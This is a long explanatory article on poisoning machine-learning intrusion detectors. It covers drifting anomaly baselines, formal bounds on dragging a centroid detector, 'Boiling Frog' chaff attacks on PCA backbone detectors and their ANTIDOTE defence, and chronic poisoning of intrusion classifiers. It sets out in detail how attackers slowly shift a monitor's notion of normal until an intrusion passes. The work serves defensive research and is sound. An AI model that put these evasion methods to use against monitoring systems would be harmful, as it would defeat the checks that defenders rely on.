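# Poisoned baselines and the insider problem in machine-learning cyber defence

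## What does a learned network defence learn, and how can an attacker reach its data?

Intrusion detection is the monitoring of a computer system or network for signs of attack. The simplest automated method compares each event with signatures, which are patterns that correspond to known threats. An anomaly detector instead uses an organisation's own records to learn a model of normal activity for a network, a machine or a user, called the baseline, and flags what departs from it. Scarfone and Mell (2012), in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS) (Draft)*, give the usual reason for using a baseline, which is that it can expose malware nobody has catalogued. A signature that looks for an infected attachment named "freepics.exe" misses the same malware under the name "freepics2.exe", but a baseline can expose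 it because an infected computer starts to send email and open connections in ways it never did before.

The method depends on trustworthy records. An attacker who supplies some of them can shift the baseline until an attack falls within it, which researchers call data poisoning. An intruder who was in the network before learning began may not need to shift the baseline, because it already includes the intruder's activity. In 2017 Deborah Frincke, then head of research at the US National Security Agency, warned more broadly of misdirection, in which an adversary controls enough of a defender's data to lead them to false conclusions.

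### One computer's uploads

This example uses one measurement from an office computer, the number of megabytes it sends out of the network each day. The figures are invented, but real systems follow the same steps.

Sensors record the time, destination and size of every connection the computer makes. A program then adds up the outgoing bytes to get one number, such as 210 MB for Tuesday. Such a number is called a feature. Commercial detectors compute many features. Splunk, which sells a detector, gives login frequency and data access volume as examples.

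Over the previous 20 working days the computer sent an average of 200 MB a day, with a standard deviation of 40 MB. Those two numbers are the whole baseline in this example. The detector scores each new day's total, *x* MB, by how many standard deviations it is above the average, (*x* − 200)/40, so Tuesday scores 0.25. The detector raises an alert when the score exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 3, that happens on any day above 320 MB. If somebody copies out a customer database on Wednesday and the total reaches 1,500 MB, the score is 32.5 and the alert goes to an analyst, who still has to find out whether the cause was theft or a large video.

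Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms usually means missing more attacks, and vice versa. If uploads followed a bell curve, a computer would cross the threshold on about one harmless day in 740. An organisation with 5,000 such computers would then get about seven false alarms a day from this feature alone, and real traffic has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts.

The detector then retrains by dropping the oldest day from its 20-day window, adding the newest and recomputing the baseline. Suppose Tuesday's total had been 290 MB. That scores 2.25, raises no alert and goes into the window. If it replaces a day of 200 MB, the average rises to 204.5 MB, the standard deviation grows to nearly 45 MB, and the threshold moves from 320 MB to just under 340 MB. The threshold rises without anyone approving the change, and by the same amount whether the extra 90 MB was a slide deck or a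 stolen file.

### Whose normal?

Some learned defences are classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. A classifier learns from examples labelled as normal or as attacks, and picks the rule that best reproduces the labels. It can be very accurate on attacks that resemble its examples, but someone has to collect and label those examples. Its own weaknesses include backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants through the training data. An anomaly detector needs no labels, only the assumption that most of its training data is harmless.

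Anomaly detectors differ in whose behaviour they describe. A profile of a whole network might show, in Scarfone and Mell's example, that email takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the internet border during working hours. Other profiles follow a single user's web browsing or the failed logins on a single machine. In the upload example, if a network has 5,000 computers like the one above and they vary independently, its daily total has a standard deviation of about 2,800 MB. Wednesday's theft, 1,300 MB above the usual amount, moves that total by less than half a standard deviation. That is too little for a network-wide baseline to detect, though a baseline for the one machine would catch it.

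*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) gives an unusually full list of what such narrow baselines record. Canale built a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 people, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day, and ran eleven families of detector on it. One family keeps 16 kinds of baseline. For each person, it records the devices, applications, datasets and computing jobs they have used and the hours they are active. For each dataset it records who reads it, and for each job the outside addresses it contacts. It also records volumes, such as the amount of data read, the usual delay before a colleague approves a sensitive operation, and every program that has run anywhere in the fleet. It raises an alert when a pair is missing from its baselines, such as a person and a dataset they have not used before, or when a volume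 is far from its mean. The baselines learn for 12 hours before any alert counts, and continue learning afterwards.

Deployed products combine the levels. Microsoft's security-monitoring product, Sentinel, sets each entity's baseline from the histories of the entity, its peers and the whole organisation.

How finely a baseline divides the records can greatly affect what it detects. In Canale's simulation, bulk theft that showed up in only one log escaped every detector that kept to a tolerable number of alerts. Adding volume baselines, including one for each account, database table and hour of the day, caught 29 of the 39 missed cases with no additional false alarms. Versions that ignored the hour raised alerts on the nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 abnormal bursts of copying between sites. The result shows what well-chosen baselines can do, but Canale wrote them after seeing the gap,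 so it doesn't show how often defenders will have them in place.

### Why this is hard without any adversary

Narrow baselines still produce many false alarms. In a company of 200 people, Canale's behavioural baselines, used alone, found 56% of the simulated attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When he allowed only ten false alarms a day, the baselines found 7% of the attacks.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had explained in 2010 why results like this should be expected. In *Outside the Closed World*, they gave five reasons why anomaly detection, though popular among researchers, was little used in working networks: a lack of suitable training data, the serious consequences of errors, the gap between detecting an anomaly and knowing what it means, the variability of traffic, and the difficulty of sound evaluation. Most of this still holds, though the gap in meaning has changed the most.

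Machine learning works best at recognising things similar to its training examples. An anomaly detector has few or no examples of what it is meant to find, so it must treat anything unlike its training data as suspect. This works only if the training data cover all normal activity, which is known as the closed-world assumption. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still cites this assumption as the central failure of learned anomaly detection, because models trained on benchmark data rarely generalise to the variety of real traffic.

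Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a network logs a million events a day, 100 of them belong to attacks, and a detector catches all 100 with a false alarm rate of 1%. It also flags about 10,000 harmless events, so only about one alert in a hundred is real. Stefan Axelsson made this argument formally in 2000, and better models do not remove the problem because they do not change how rare attacks are. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a qualitative study of 25 practitioners in security operations, describes analysts who spend much of their time checking false alarms by hand and risk overlooking real threats as a result.

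Sommer and Paxson used "semantic gap" to mean that "unusual" is not the same as "malicious". A score of 32.5 doesn't explain why the computer sent so much. Scarfone and Mell likewise note that analysts often struggle to work out what caused an alert. Language models now offer some help by reading the events behind an alert and proposing an explanation. In Canale's simulation, the models closed about 90% of the false alarms they saw, but they also closed alerts on real attacks, leaving 31–44% of the attacks that earlier stages had found with no alert. When fixed rules first decided which alerts a model could close, the system lost no attacks in three simulated worlds and four in three new ones. Language models have therefore narrowed the gap, but using them can cause attacks to be missed. The practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* seem to share this view, since most value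 language models for reports and summaries but reject them for core decisions such as detection.

Real logs show variability best. Canale ran his detectors on 58 days of authentication records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include logins by a red team, a group hired to act as intruders. People there constantly log in to machines they have never used before, so the signals for new behaviour fired 32,000 times a day. Within a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the detectors found red-team activity once.

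Canale built a simulator because large providers do not release their logs, and he describes its positive results as best cases. The simulator's default population is much more uniform than any of the real or reference datasets he compared it with. Even in the simulation, the complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on and 17% of attacks of types held out from tuning, so a detection rate means very little without a statement of which attacks the designers had in mind.

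Sommer and Paxson advised defenders to keep a learned detector's task narrow rather than give up on learning, and Canale's baselines by account, table and hour are a good example of why. But false alarms still put pressure on defenders to raise the alert threshold, and a higher threshold lets an attacker depart further from ordinary activity without triggering an alert.

### Why the baseline must move

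A defender could learn a baseline once, check it carefully and freeze it. Scarfone and Mell call this a static profile, and observe that it eventually becomes inaccurate because systems and networks change. For example, new staff join, software updates arrive, or a department moves its files to another provider. The profile can also miss existing tasks, such as monthly maintenance with large file transfers, which may not occur during a training period of days or weeks and sets off an alert when it next runs.

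Change also affects learned classifiers. Canale trained one on three months of malware and harmless files and set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Over the next eleven months, the actual rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Over the same period, malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples. With monthly retraining, the classifier kept detecting at least 96% of malware.

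Products therefore retrain routinely. Microsoft Sentinel uses lookback windows of 7 to 180 days to describe activity in Amazon's cloud. For user activity, according to Microsoft's reference pages, the software compiles a new baseline each time it needs one, using a set lookback period for each activity. In such a design, recent records serve as the model, so there is no separate training step at which somebody could inspect the data.

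Outsiders can add to the data that a detector learns from. NIST (2025), in its current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines data poisoning as control over part of the training data through "inserting or modifying training samples". To modify a stored record, an attacker has to break into the place where the defender keeps it, but inserting one only requires doing something that the sensors will log. Every connection, web request or failed login leaves a record that the detector will later learn from.

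Adding records is the weaker power because the attacker cannot delete the honest records, which keep arriving and dilute the false ones, or decide how the defender labels anything. The attacker's reach also depends on the feature being measured. An outsider cannot directly make the office computer upload more, but can raise a public web server's outgoing volume by downloading from it. Someone who already controls the office computer, through malware or a stolen password, can add to its upload total at will.

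Giving each machine its own baseline makes a theft visible, but it also lets whoever controls the machine supply a large share of the data that define its normal behaviour. An extra 90 MB a day is negligible in the total for 5,000 computers, but it moved a single machine's threshold by almost 20 MB in one day. Comparing the machine with its peers limits this, because the attacker would have to change the peers' behaviour too.

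An obvious precaution is to keep flagged events out of the retraining window. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) analyses a detector that admits new data only if the current model classifies them as normal. This rule keeps the 1,500 MB day out of the baseline but not the 290 MB day, and each such day widens the range the detector will accept next. Barreno and colleagues warn that continuous updating may make attacks on training simpler, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. Scarfone and Mell likewise describe an attacker who starts with small amounts of malicious activity and increases them slowly enough for the profile to absorb them. They add that malicious activity also gets into profiles without such effort, which they call a common problem with anomaly-based products.

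### A map of the attacks

Barreno and colleagues also proposed the classification that later work builds on. They use "attack" only for actions against the learning system, and "intrusion" for actions against the computers behind it. The thief therefore commits an intrusion by copying the database, while anything the thief does to make the detector miss the copying is an attack.

They sort attacks by three properties. The first is influence. Causative attacks alter the training process through its data, while exploratory attacks look for weaknesses in the trained model, for instance by probing it. The second is the security violation. Integrity attacks make intrusions pass as normal, while availability attacks cause so many false alarms and missed intrusions that the system is useless. The third is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks, which serve one particular intrusion, to indiscriminate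 attacks, for which any intrusion will do. The first two properties give four combinations, which the upload example can illustrate.

| | Integrity: intrusions pass as normal | Availability: errors make the detector useless |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative: acts on training data** | Raise uploads step by step until the planned theft lies below the threshold | Distort the baseline until ordinary days set off alarms and staff switch the detector off |
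| **Exploratory: acts on the finished model** | Split the theft into portions small enough for the existing threshold | Find harmless activity that the detector misjudges, and produce a lot of it |

Poisoning attacks fill the top row. Evasion, at the bottom left, means shaping an intrusion to look normal to a model without tampering with its training. Most of the research on poisoned baselines concerns the top left, where the attacker wants one intrusion to go undetected while the detector appears to work normally. Availability attacks are easier to notice, but they exploit the fact that the people who read the alerts are already short of time.

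NIST keeps the division between training and deployment but adds privacy as a third thing an attacker can violate, by extracting information about the model or its training data. It also lists what the attacker must control for each attack, such as the training data, the labels or the inputs to the finished model. Backdoors need control of both the training data and the later inputs, so they belong in both rows of the table.

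Writers don't always use these terms as the table does. Scarfone and Mell call the slow corruption of a profile "evasion", though it is causative on Barreno and colleagues' definitions. This is partly understandable, because continuous retraining makes the two hard to separate in practice. A thief who knows nothing about machine learning might send out only an extra 40 MB a day to stay inconspicuous. On most days the total stays below the 320 MB threshold, but each of those days enters the retraining window. After 20 working days, every day in the window includes some of the theft, and the thief has unintentionally raised the average to 240 MB and the threshold to 360 MB.

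## How far can a patient attacker drag the baseline, in theory?

The thief who sends out an extra 40 MB a day gains nothing more once the threshold has risen by 40 MB. A more deliberate attacker would keep increasing the amount. How far the threshold can move, and how much data that takes, depends on seemingly minor details of the learning rule, such as which old records the detector drops. Researchers have worked this out exactly for one very simple detector, which treats normal activity as a ball around the average of past data.

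In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) count PAYL and Anagram, two research systems that inspect the contents of network traffic, as special cases of this detector. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) begin their account of attacks on training data with the same model.

### The ball and its update rules

Suppose a detector measures several features of each event and treats the event as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. It averages the *n* points in its training data to find a centre, *c*, and accepts a new point, *x*, as normal if its distance from *c* is at most a fixed radius, *r*. The accepted region is a ball, or a range if there is only one feature. If the defender of the office computer kept the threshold at 120 MB above the average and never recomputed the standard deviation, the centre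 would be 200 MB and the radius 120 MB.

Real data rarely form a neat ball. But the detector can use functions called kernels to map the data into a space with more dimensions, where a ball can match an irregular region of the original measurements. Kloft and Laskov's mathematics also applies there.

The detector ignores any point outside the ball and uses each accepted point to update the centre. If it keeps every point it has ever accepted, and already holds *m* of them, the new centre is

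*c* + (*x* − *c*)/(*m* + 1).

If it keeps a window of *n* points, it has to drop an old point, *y*, for each new one, and the new centre is

*c* + (*x* − *y*)/*n*.

The attacker wants the detector to accept one point outside the ball, called the target, such as a web request that carries an exploit. As before, the attacker can only add points. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement, *D*, which is the distance the centre has moved towards the target, divided by the radius. The ball extends one radius from its centre, so a target 3 radii from the original centre is classed as normal once *D* reaches 2.

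Poison points outside the ball are useless, because the detector never learns from them. Any point inside can be written as *c* + *b*, where *b* is an arrow no longer than *r*. Under unlimited memory, the point moves the centre by *b*/(*m* + 1), and only the part of *b* that points towards the target helps the attacker. That part is largest when *b* has length *r* and points straight at the target, so the best poison point is where the line from the centre to the target meets the edge of the ball. The same holds for a window if the attacker's choice of point does not affect which old point the detector drops. Once the centre has moved, the edge is slightly closer to the target, and the attacker places the next poison point there.

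### Keeping everything or forgetting

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analysed the detector with unlimited memory in 2006. Starting from *n* honest points, the first poison point moves the centre by 1/(*n* + 1) radii, the second by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. In Kloft and Laskov's version of the proof, these shrinking steps add up to

*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

after *i* poison points, so the attacker needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) of them. The cost grows exponentially with the shift. Barreno and colleagues, whose group included both Nelson and Joseph, give the reason: points placed early in the attack end up behind the moving centre and weigh it down.

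Kloft and Laskov found this result too optimistic to be useful. A detector that never forgets adapts to honest change as slowly as it adapts to poison, which defeats the purpose of retraining. They therefore studied a window of fixed size. In the easiest version to analyse, which they call average-out, the detector drops no actual record and instead removes one point's worth of weight at the current centre. Each poison point then moves the centre by *r*/*n*, and the steps never shrink. After *i* points,

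*D* = *i*/*n*,

so the cost grows only in proportion to the shift. The difference is large for distant targets, as the figures for *n* = 1,000 show.

| Target's distance from the centre | Shift needed | Poison points, average-out window | Poison points, unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 radii | 2 radii | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| 6 radii | 5 radii | 5,000 | about 147,000 |

Doubling the distance makes the attack 2.5 times as expensive against the window and 23 times as expensive against unlimited memory.

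Distances in this table are measured in radii, and the defender chooses the radius. Barreno and colleagues note that a tight ball is harder to drag for this reason. Suppose a defender makes the radius 50% larger to reduce false alarms. A target that was 3 radii away is now 2 new radii away, and the attacker needs 1,000 points instead of 2,000. Enlarging the radius to reduce false alarms therefore makes both poisoning and evasion easier.

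The figures in the table are also for a detector that updates after every point, but many detectors retrain in batches, for example every night. Barreno and colleagues show that a single retraining can move the centre by at most one radius, however many poison points the attacker supplies, because an average cannot lie beyond the farthest point included in it. With nightly retraining, a shift of 5 radii therefore takes at least five nights. An attacker who wants to finish in fewer nights has to send more points in total than one who spreads them over more nights.

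### Which old point should go?

A defender could try to restore some of the protection by changing the rule for dropping points. Kloft and Laskov compared four such rules. Dropping a random point has the same expected effect as average-out, because a randomly chosen point is, on average, at the centre.

Dropping the oldest point is the rule behind the lookback windows of commercial products. Kloft and Laskov put it in the same class as average-out, since the attacker knows in advance which point will go. But their update formula implies that this rule is worse for the defender. During the first window, every dropped point is legitimate and lies, on average, at the original centre. Each replacement therefore moves the centre in proportion to the distance from the original centre to the current edge, which keeps growing. The displacement after *i* points is about (1 + 1/*n*)^*i* − 1, or 1.72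 radii after 1,000 points, compared with 1 under average-out. From then on the detector is dropping poison points, and progress settles at about 2 radii per window. The target at 3 radii becomes normal after about 1,160 points, and the one at 6 radii after about 2,670.

The fourth rule, nearest-out, looks more promising. The detector drops whichever stored point is closest to the new one, which keeps the window varied. A poison point can then move the centre only by the gap between itself and its nearest neighbour. For each stored point, the attacker has to find the most useful position in the region where that point is the nearest, then choose the best of these positions, instead of simply using the edge of the ball. Some old points can also become impossible to remove if the ball moves so far that they are no longer the nearest neighbour of any acceptable point. They stay in the window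 and hold the centre back, so a careful attacker removes them early.

Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on windows of 100 artificial points with between 2 and 100 dimensions, adding 500 poison points each time. The attacker's progress was still linear. With few dimensions, it was about as slow as against unlimited memory, but with many it was faster than against average-out, because points lie farther apart and each replacement covers a larger gap. Network detectors usually have many dimensions, which removes most of the rule's advantage.

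None of the four rules protects a detector if an attacker supplies all the new data. A larger window slows the attack proportionally, but it also slows the detector's response to legitimate changes in the data.

### When honest data keep arriving

In most settings the attacker supplies only some of the data. Kloft and Laskov model this by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability *v* and from honest activity otherwise. The honest points vary, but their average stays at the original centre. They initially assume that the detector accepts every honest point, even one outside the moving ball.

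Under average-out, each poison point pushes the centre outwards by 1/*n* radii. Each honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average, so the pull grows as the centre moves away. The two balance when *v* = (1 − *v*)*D*, that is, when

*D* = *v*/(1 − *v*).

The full theorem gives the expected displacement after *i* arrivals, honest and poisoned together, as (1 − *a*) × *v*/(1 − *v*), where *a* = (1 − (1 − *v*)/*n*)^*i*. As *i* grows, *a* shrinks towards zero and the displacement levels off at the balance point. An attacker with 5% of the data can shift the centre by about 0.05 radii, one with 20% by 0.25 and one with 50% by a full radius. With a window of 1,000 points and a 5% share, the attacker achieves 61% of the possible shift after 1,000 arrivals and 99% after 5,000, so waiting longer gains almost nothing. The attacker would need two-thirds of all the data to reach the nearer target in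 the table and five-sixths to reach the farther one.

The size of the window appears only in *a*, so a larger window delays the attacker without lowering the limit. A larger window does make the limit more reliable, because the theorem describes the average shift and the actual centre varies randomly around it. For a 5% share and a window of 1,000 points, Kloft and Laskov's bound limits the standard deviation of this variation to 0.024 radii once the shift has settled. For a window of 20 points, the bound is 0.17 radii, more than three times the shift itself, so an attacker who needs to succeed only once can wait for a lucky fluctuation.

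The protection this limit offers depends on what counts as a data point. The baseline for the office computer contains one number per day, and whoever controls the machine can add to that number every day. The attacker's share is then effectively 100%, and there is no limit. If the threshold stays 120 MB above the average of the last 20 days, the attacker could make a 1,500 MB day look normal in about 107 days. If the average instead covered all past days, this would take about a thousand years.

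The assumption that the detector accepts all honest points becomes unrealistic when the shift is large. If honest points are spread evenly over a disc, moving the ball by one radius leaves about 61% of them outside. A real detector would reject those points, so they would no longer pull the centre back, and the attack would speed up.

But each rejected honest point is also a false alarm, and a defender can count false alarms. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a detector that returns to its original, safe centre whenever its false alarm rate passes a cap, *α*. The expected displacement is then at most

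(*v* + *α*(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − *α*)).

With a cap of zero, this equals the earlier limit. With a 5% share, raising the cap from zero to 0.5% raises the limit only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. The proof requires honest data to be symmetrical along the direction of the attack, so that returning to the original centre never gives the attacker a net push.

### Tests on web traffic

A thief with 1,300 MB to move has little reason to spend months dragging a threshold. The thief could bring each day's total up to 320 MB and get the data out in about 11 days without raising an alert, even if the baseline never moved. Poisoning makes more sense when an attack can't be split up, as is usually true of an exploit in a web request. Kloft and Laskov tested their results on that case.

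The experiment's honest data were 2,950 web requests drawn at random from 145,069 recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. The attack data were 69 examples of 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing defences. Each request was represented by the three-byte sequences it contains, which gives a space of nearly 17 million dimensions, although about 250 were enough to capture 99% of the variation.

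The exploits lay very close to normal traffic. The nearest was only 0.058 radii beyond the edge of the ball and the farthest 0.179. At these distances, the choice between a window and unlimited memory hardly matters. For the farthest exploit and *n* = 1,000, the formulas give 179 poison points with average-out and 196 with unlimited memory. Nelson and Joseph proved that with unlimited memory the number of poison points needed grows exponentially with distance, but this protects only against targets much farther away than these.

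In the first experiment, the attacker supplied all the new data to a nearest-out detector with a window of 250 requests. Every exploit got through after the attacker had replaced between 2% and 35% of the window (roughly 5 to 88 requests). The centre moved at about half the speed that the average-out formula predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to the attacker having to approximate the ideal points, because many points in the space do not correspond to any request that could actually be sent. The requests used in their place also tend to be long, which could attract attention.

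They then calculated what share of the traffic the attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving. This ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% across the 20 exploits. Simulated attacks on an average-out detector closely matched these predictions. For the farthest exploit, predicted to need 15.2%, the attack failed with a 14% share and succeeded with 16%. For the nearest, predicted to need 5.5%, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

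An attacker could feasibly have supplied a share of this size on the network Kloft and Laskov recorded. The institute received about 14,500 requests a day, so a share of 15.2% would have taken about 2,600 extra requests a day, or one every 33 seconds. Kloft and Laskov suggest that such shares could make an attack on a highly visible site impractical, which may be true of the largest sites.

To set the false alarm cap, they started with a ball that excluded 0.1% of honest requests and measured how far the false alarm rate rose during attacks of 10,000 steps. They concluded that a cap of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. To estimate the rate reliably, they suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it. They knew which requests in the experiment were honest, but a defender would need analysts to find out which alarms were false.

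### What the bounds assume

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the exact position of the ball throughout. The assumption is deliberately cautious and follows the usual principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. It is also fairly realistic, because someone who can observe traffic to the same application can collect almost the same training data. Wang (2026) shows in *Securing Machine Learning* that even an attacker without such access can work out the centre and radius of ball-shaped models from their yes-or-no answers alone.

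Other assumptions favour the defender. The first ball comes from purely honest data, so the limits don't cover an intruder whose activity is already part of the original average. The radius also stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov defend this by arguing that operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at alarms, and that a self-adjusting radius would give the attacker something else to poison. The original upload detector does adjust itself. A single 290 MB day raised its threshold by almost 20 MB, of which only 4.5 MB came from the higher average. The rest came from the larger standard deviation, which a model with a fixed radius leaves out.

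The limit on displacement also holds only if the average of honest activity stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov could not test this, because they drew the honest traffic at random from the recorded requests, in one experiment repeatedly from the same 500. In the model, any change in honest traffic toward the target adds to the attacker's shift. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only 0.053 radii, too little to get even the nearest of the 20 exploits accepted. If ordinary changes in the traffic moved the centre another 0.13 radii the same way, that attacker could get the farthest one accepted.

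## Does gradual poisoning work against realistic detectors?

The detector in the previous section learns an average and a distance from it. Most practical detectors also learn how measurements vary together, for example that traffic on two links peaks at the same hour, or that a tank's water level rises when its inflow valve is open. To poison such a detector, an attacker has to change the learned relationships as well as the typical values. Researchers have tried this on a detector for internet backbones, on several intrusion classifiers and on neural networks that monitor water plants. The attacks worked well against the backbone detector and the classifiers, but most of those against the first plant detector failed, even though the attacker knew everything about it.

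### How a backbone detector defines normal

A backbone network connects sites in different cities. A flow is the traffic that enters the network at one site and leaves at another. Each flow crosses one or more links, and each link carries many flows, so a flood of traffic in one flow can go unnoticed in the links' total traffic. In 2004 Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed finding such floods with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising data with many dimensions.

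The detector records the traffic volume on every link at regular intervals and treats each set of volumes as one point in a space with one dimension per link. Traffic rises and falls with the time of day across the network, so the points spread widely in a few directions and very little in the others. PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. On Abilene, a backbone network for research in the United States, four directions captured most of the variation across 54 measured links.

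Those four directions form the normal subspace. The detector splits each new measurement into the part within this subspace and a remainder, the residual, and raises an alert when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. A flood in one flow adds the same amount of traffic to every link on its route and none elsewhere. Ordinary daily changes in traffic rarely produce that pattern, so most of the flood ends up in the residual.

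PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so an attacker can influence which directions it treats as normal. Sending extra traffic along one flow in irregular bursts increases the variance in the direction that a later flood on that flow will take. With enough extra traffic, the normal subspace tilts towards that direction. A flood of size *δ* at an angle *φ* to the subspace adds *δ* sin *φ* to the residual, which is the whole flood at a right angle and half of it at 30 degrees. Because the detector squares the residual, the flood on its own scores only a quarter as much at 30 degrees as at a right angle.

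### One week of poison, or several

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied an attacker who wants to send a denial-of-service flood (enough traffic to overwhelm its target) across the backbone without raising an alert. The attacker controls a router or customers' machines where the flow enters the network. From there, the attacker can add junk traffic, which the paper calls chaff, but cannot delay or remove anyone else's traffic. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's measurements, excluding those it flagged.

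The paper compares attackers with different amounts of information. An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker can see the current volume, *y*, on the link where the flow enters, and adds (max(0, *y* − *α*))^*θ*, where *α* is usually the link's average and *θ* sets the strength. This adds chaff to existing peaks, where it increases the variance most. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues regard these powers as unrealistic and use them to find the limit of the method. Even this attacker does best by putting all the chaff on the target flow's own route, so an attacker who controls only one site is at a disadvantage only because it has less information.

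For the one-week attacks, they used 2004 traffic between 12 sites on the Abilene network. This gave 144 flows, each measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. They poisoned one week, retrained the detector, and then simulated a flood on every flow at every interval of the following week, about 290,000 floods. They chose the two weeks in which the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest floods.

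*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had already reported results for the locally informed attacker. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. That share doubled when the attacker added an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the flow, and rose to 24% with 10% more. With the same 10%, the globally informed attacker in the 2009 paper got 38% of floods through. With about 30%, it got more than 90% through, but Rubinstein and colleagues warn that someone would probably notice so much added traffic.

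The gradual version, called "Boiling Frog", starts with a small *θ* and raises it each week as the retrained detectors become more tolerant. According to the 2008 summary, raising the volume by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares four schedules in which the poison grows by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two faster schedules greatly increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks, while the two slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

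A patient attacker therefore seems to achieve more with less traffic, but the comparison is loose because the 2009 paper tested the one-week attacks on recorded traffic and the gradual attacks on synthetic traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much that PCA didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even with no attacker. So they fitted daily and weekly cycles to one recorded week, added random noise and occasional anomalies, and generated as many weeks as they needed, all with the same typical pattern.

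They argue that steady traffic is the easy case for PCA, so a failure there is strong evidence against it. This is a fair criticism of the detector, but weaker evidence of how long the attack would take on a real network, where ordinary changes might hide the chaff or undo several weeks of it. Their argument also implies that the detector would have worked badly on this backbone before anyone attacked it. In 2007, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had found in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that PCA was hard to tune for practical use on Abilene and on the European backbone Geant. Routing failures alone could distort its normal subspace.

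Some flows were vulnerable without any poisoning. In 24 weeks of data, Nelson found that the flows between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently had low residuals because they already lay close to the normal subspace. An attacker who can choose where to send a flood may need little or no chaff.

### What ANTIDOTE recovered

Rubinstein and colleagues found that giving PCA more components did not protect it. ANTIDOTE instead changes how the detector measures spread. PCA uses the variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median, multiplied by a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, changing the 5 to 50 raises the standard deviation from 1.6 to 21 but does not change the median absolute deviation.

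No formula gives the direction with the largest median absolute deviation, so ANTIDOTE searches for it with the existing PCA-GRID algorithm. The algorithm tries a grid of angles between its best direction so far and each axis in turn, keeps the best angle, and narrows the range of angles on each pass. It then removes the direction it found from the data and looks for the next one. It also centres the data on a form of median instead of the mean.

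Rubinstein and colleagues had to replace the alert threshold too. The original formula assumes that residuals follow a bell curve, but the actual residuals had many more extreme values. With PCA-GRID, this formula put the threshold so low that much normal traffic would have set off alarms. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimates its parameters from medians so that the poison can't easily move the threshold either.

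Each detector was judged by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen flood a higher score than a randomly chosen normal measurement. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Without poison, PCA and ANTIDOTE performed about equally well, so the defence sacrificed almost no performance. With 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, PCA deteriorated badly and ANTIDOTE only slightly, and ANTIDOTE was the better detector on nearly all of the 144 flows. With moderate amounts of chaff, PCA's performance approached that of guessing. ANTIDOTE also discarded more of the poisoned training data, which matters most for gradual attacks.

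### Chronic poisoning of classifiers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *BEBP*, test poisoning against classifiers that learn from both normal traffic and attacks. They assume that the attacker knows the training data and can see how the current classifier labels an example, but doesn't know which learning method the classifier uses. The attacker can add new records whenever the classifier retrains, but cannot alter existing records or their labels.

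A classifier draws a boundary between normal measurements and attacks. The poisoning attack starts with normal examples near the edge of the normal region and moves each one outwards in steps. When a step crosses the boundary, the algorithm goes back and takes steps a third as long. This produces artificial examples that the classifier only just accepts as normal. The attacker adds these to the training data as normal examples, and when the classifier retrains, its boundary moves slightly into the attack region. The next round starts from the new boundary. Li and colleagues call this "chronic poisoning" and compare it to the Boiling Frog attack.

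They tested it on KDDCUP99, NSL-KDD (a revision of KDDCUP99) and a sample of traffic that Kyoto University collected over five days in August 2009. They targeted naive Bayes, logistic regression and four versions of the support vector machine, all standard classifiers. Each attack ran for 15 rounds with a poisoning ratio of 7%, and the results are averages of ten runs.

| Classifier | KDDCUP99 accuracy, before → after | Kyoto accuracy, before → after |
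|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 93% → 37% | 95% → 57% |
| Logistic regression | 98% → 81% | 98% → 54% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 98% → 73% | 99% → 54% |
| Support vector machine, radial | 98% → 75% | 98% → 54% |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid | 96% → 70% | 97% → 48% |
| Support vector machine, polynomial | 93% → 40% | 93% → 41% |

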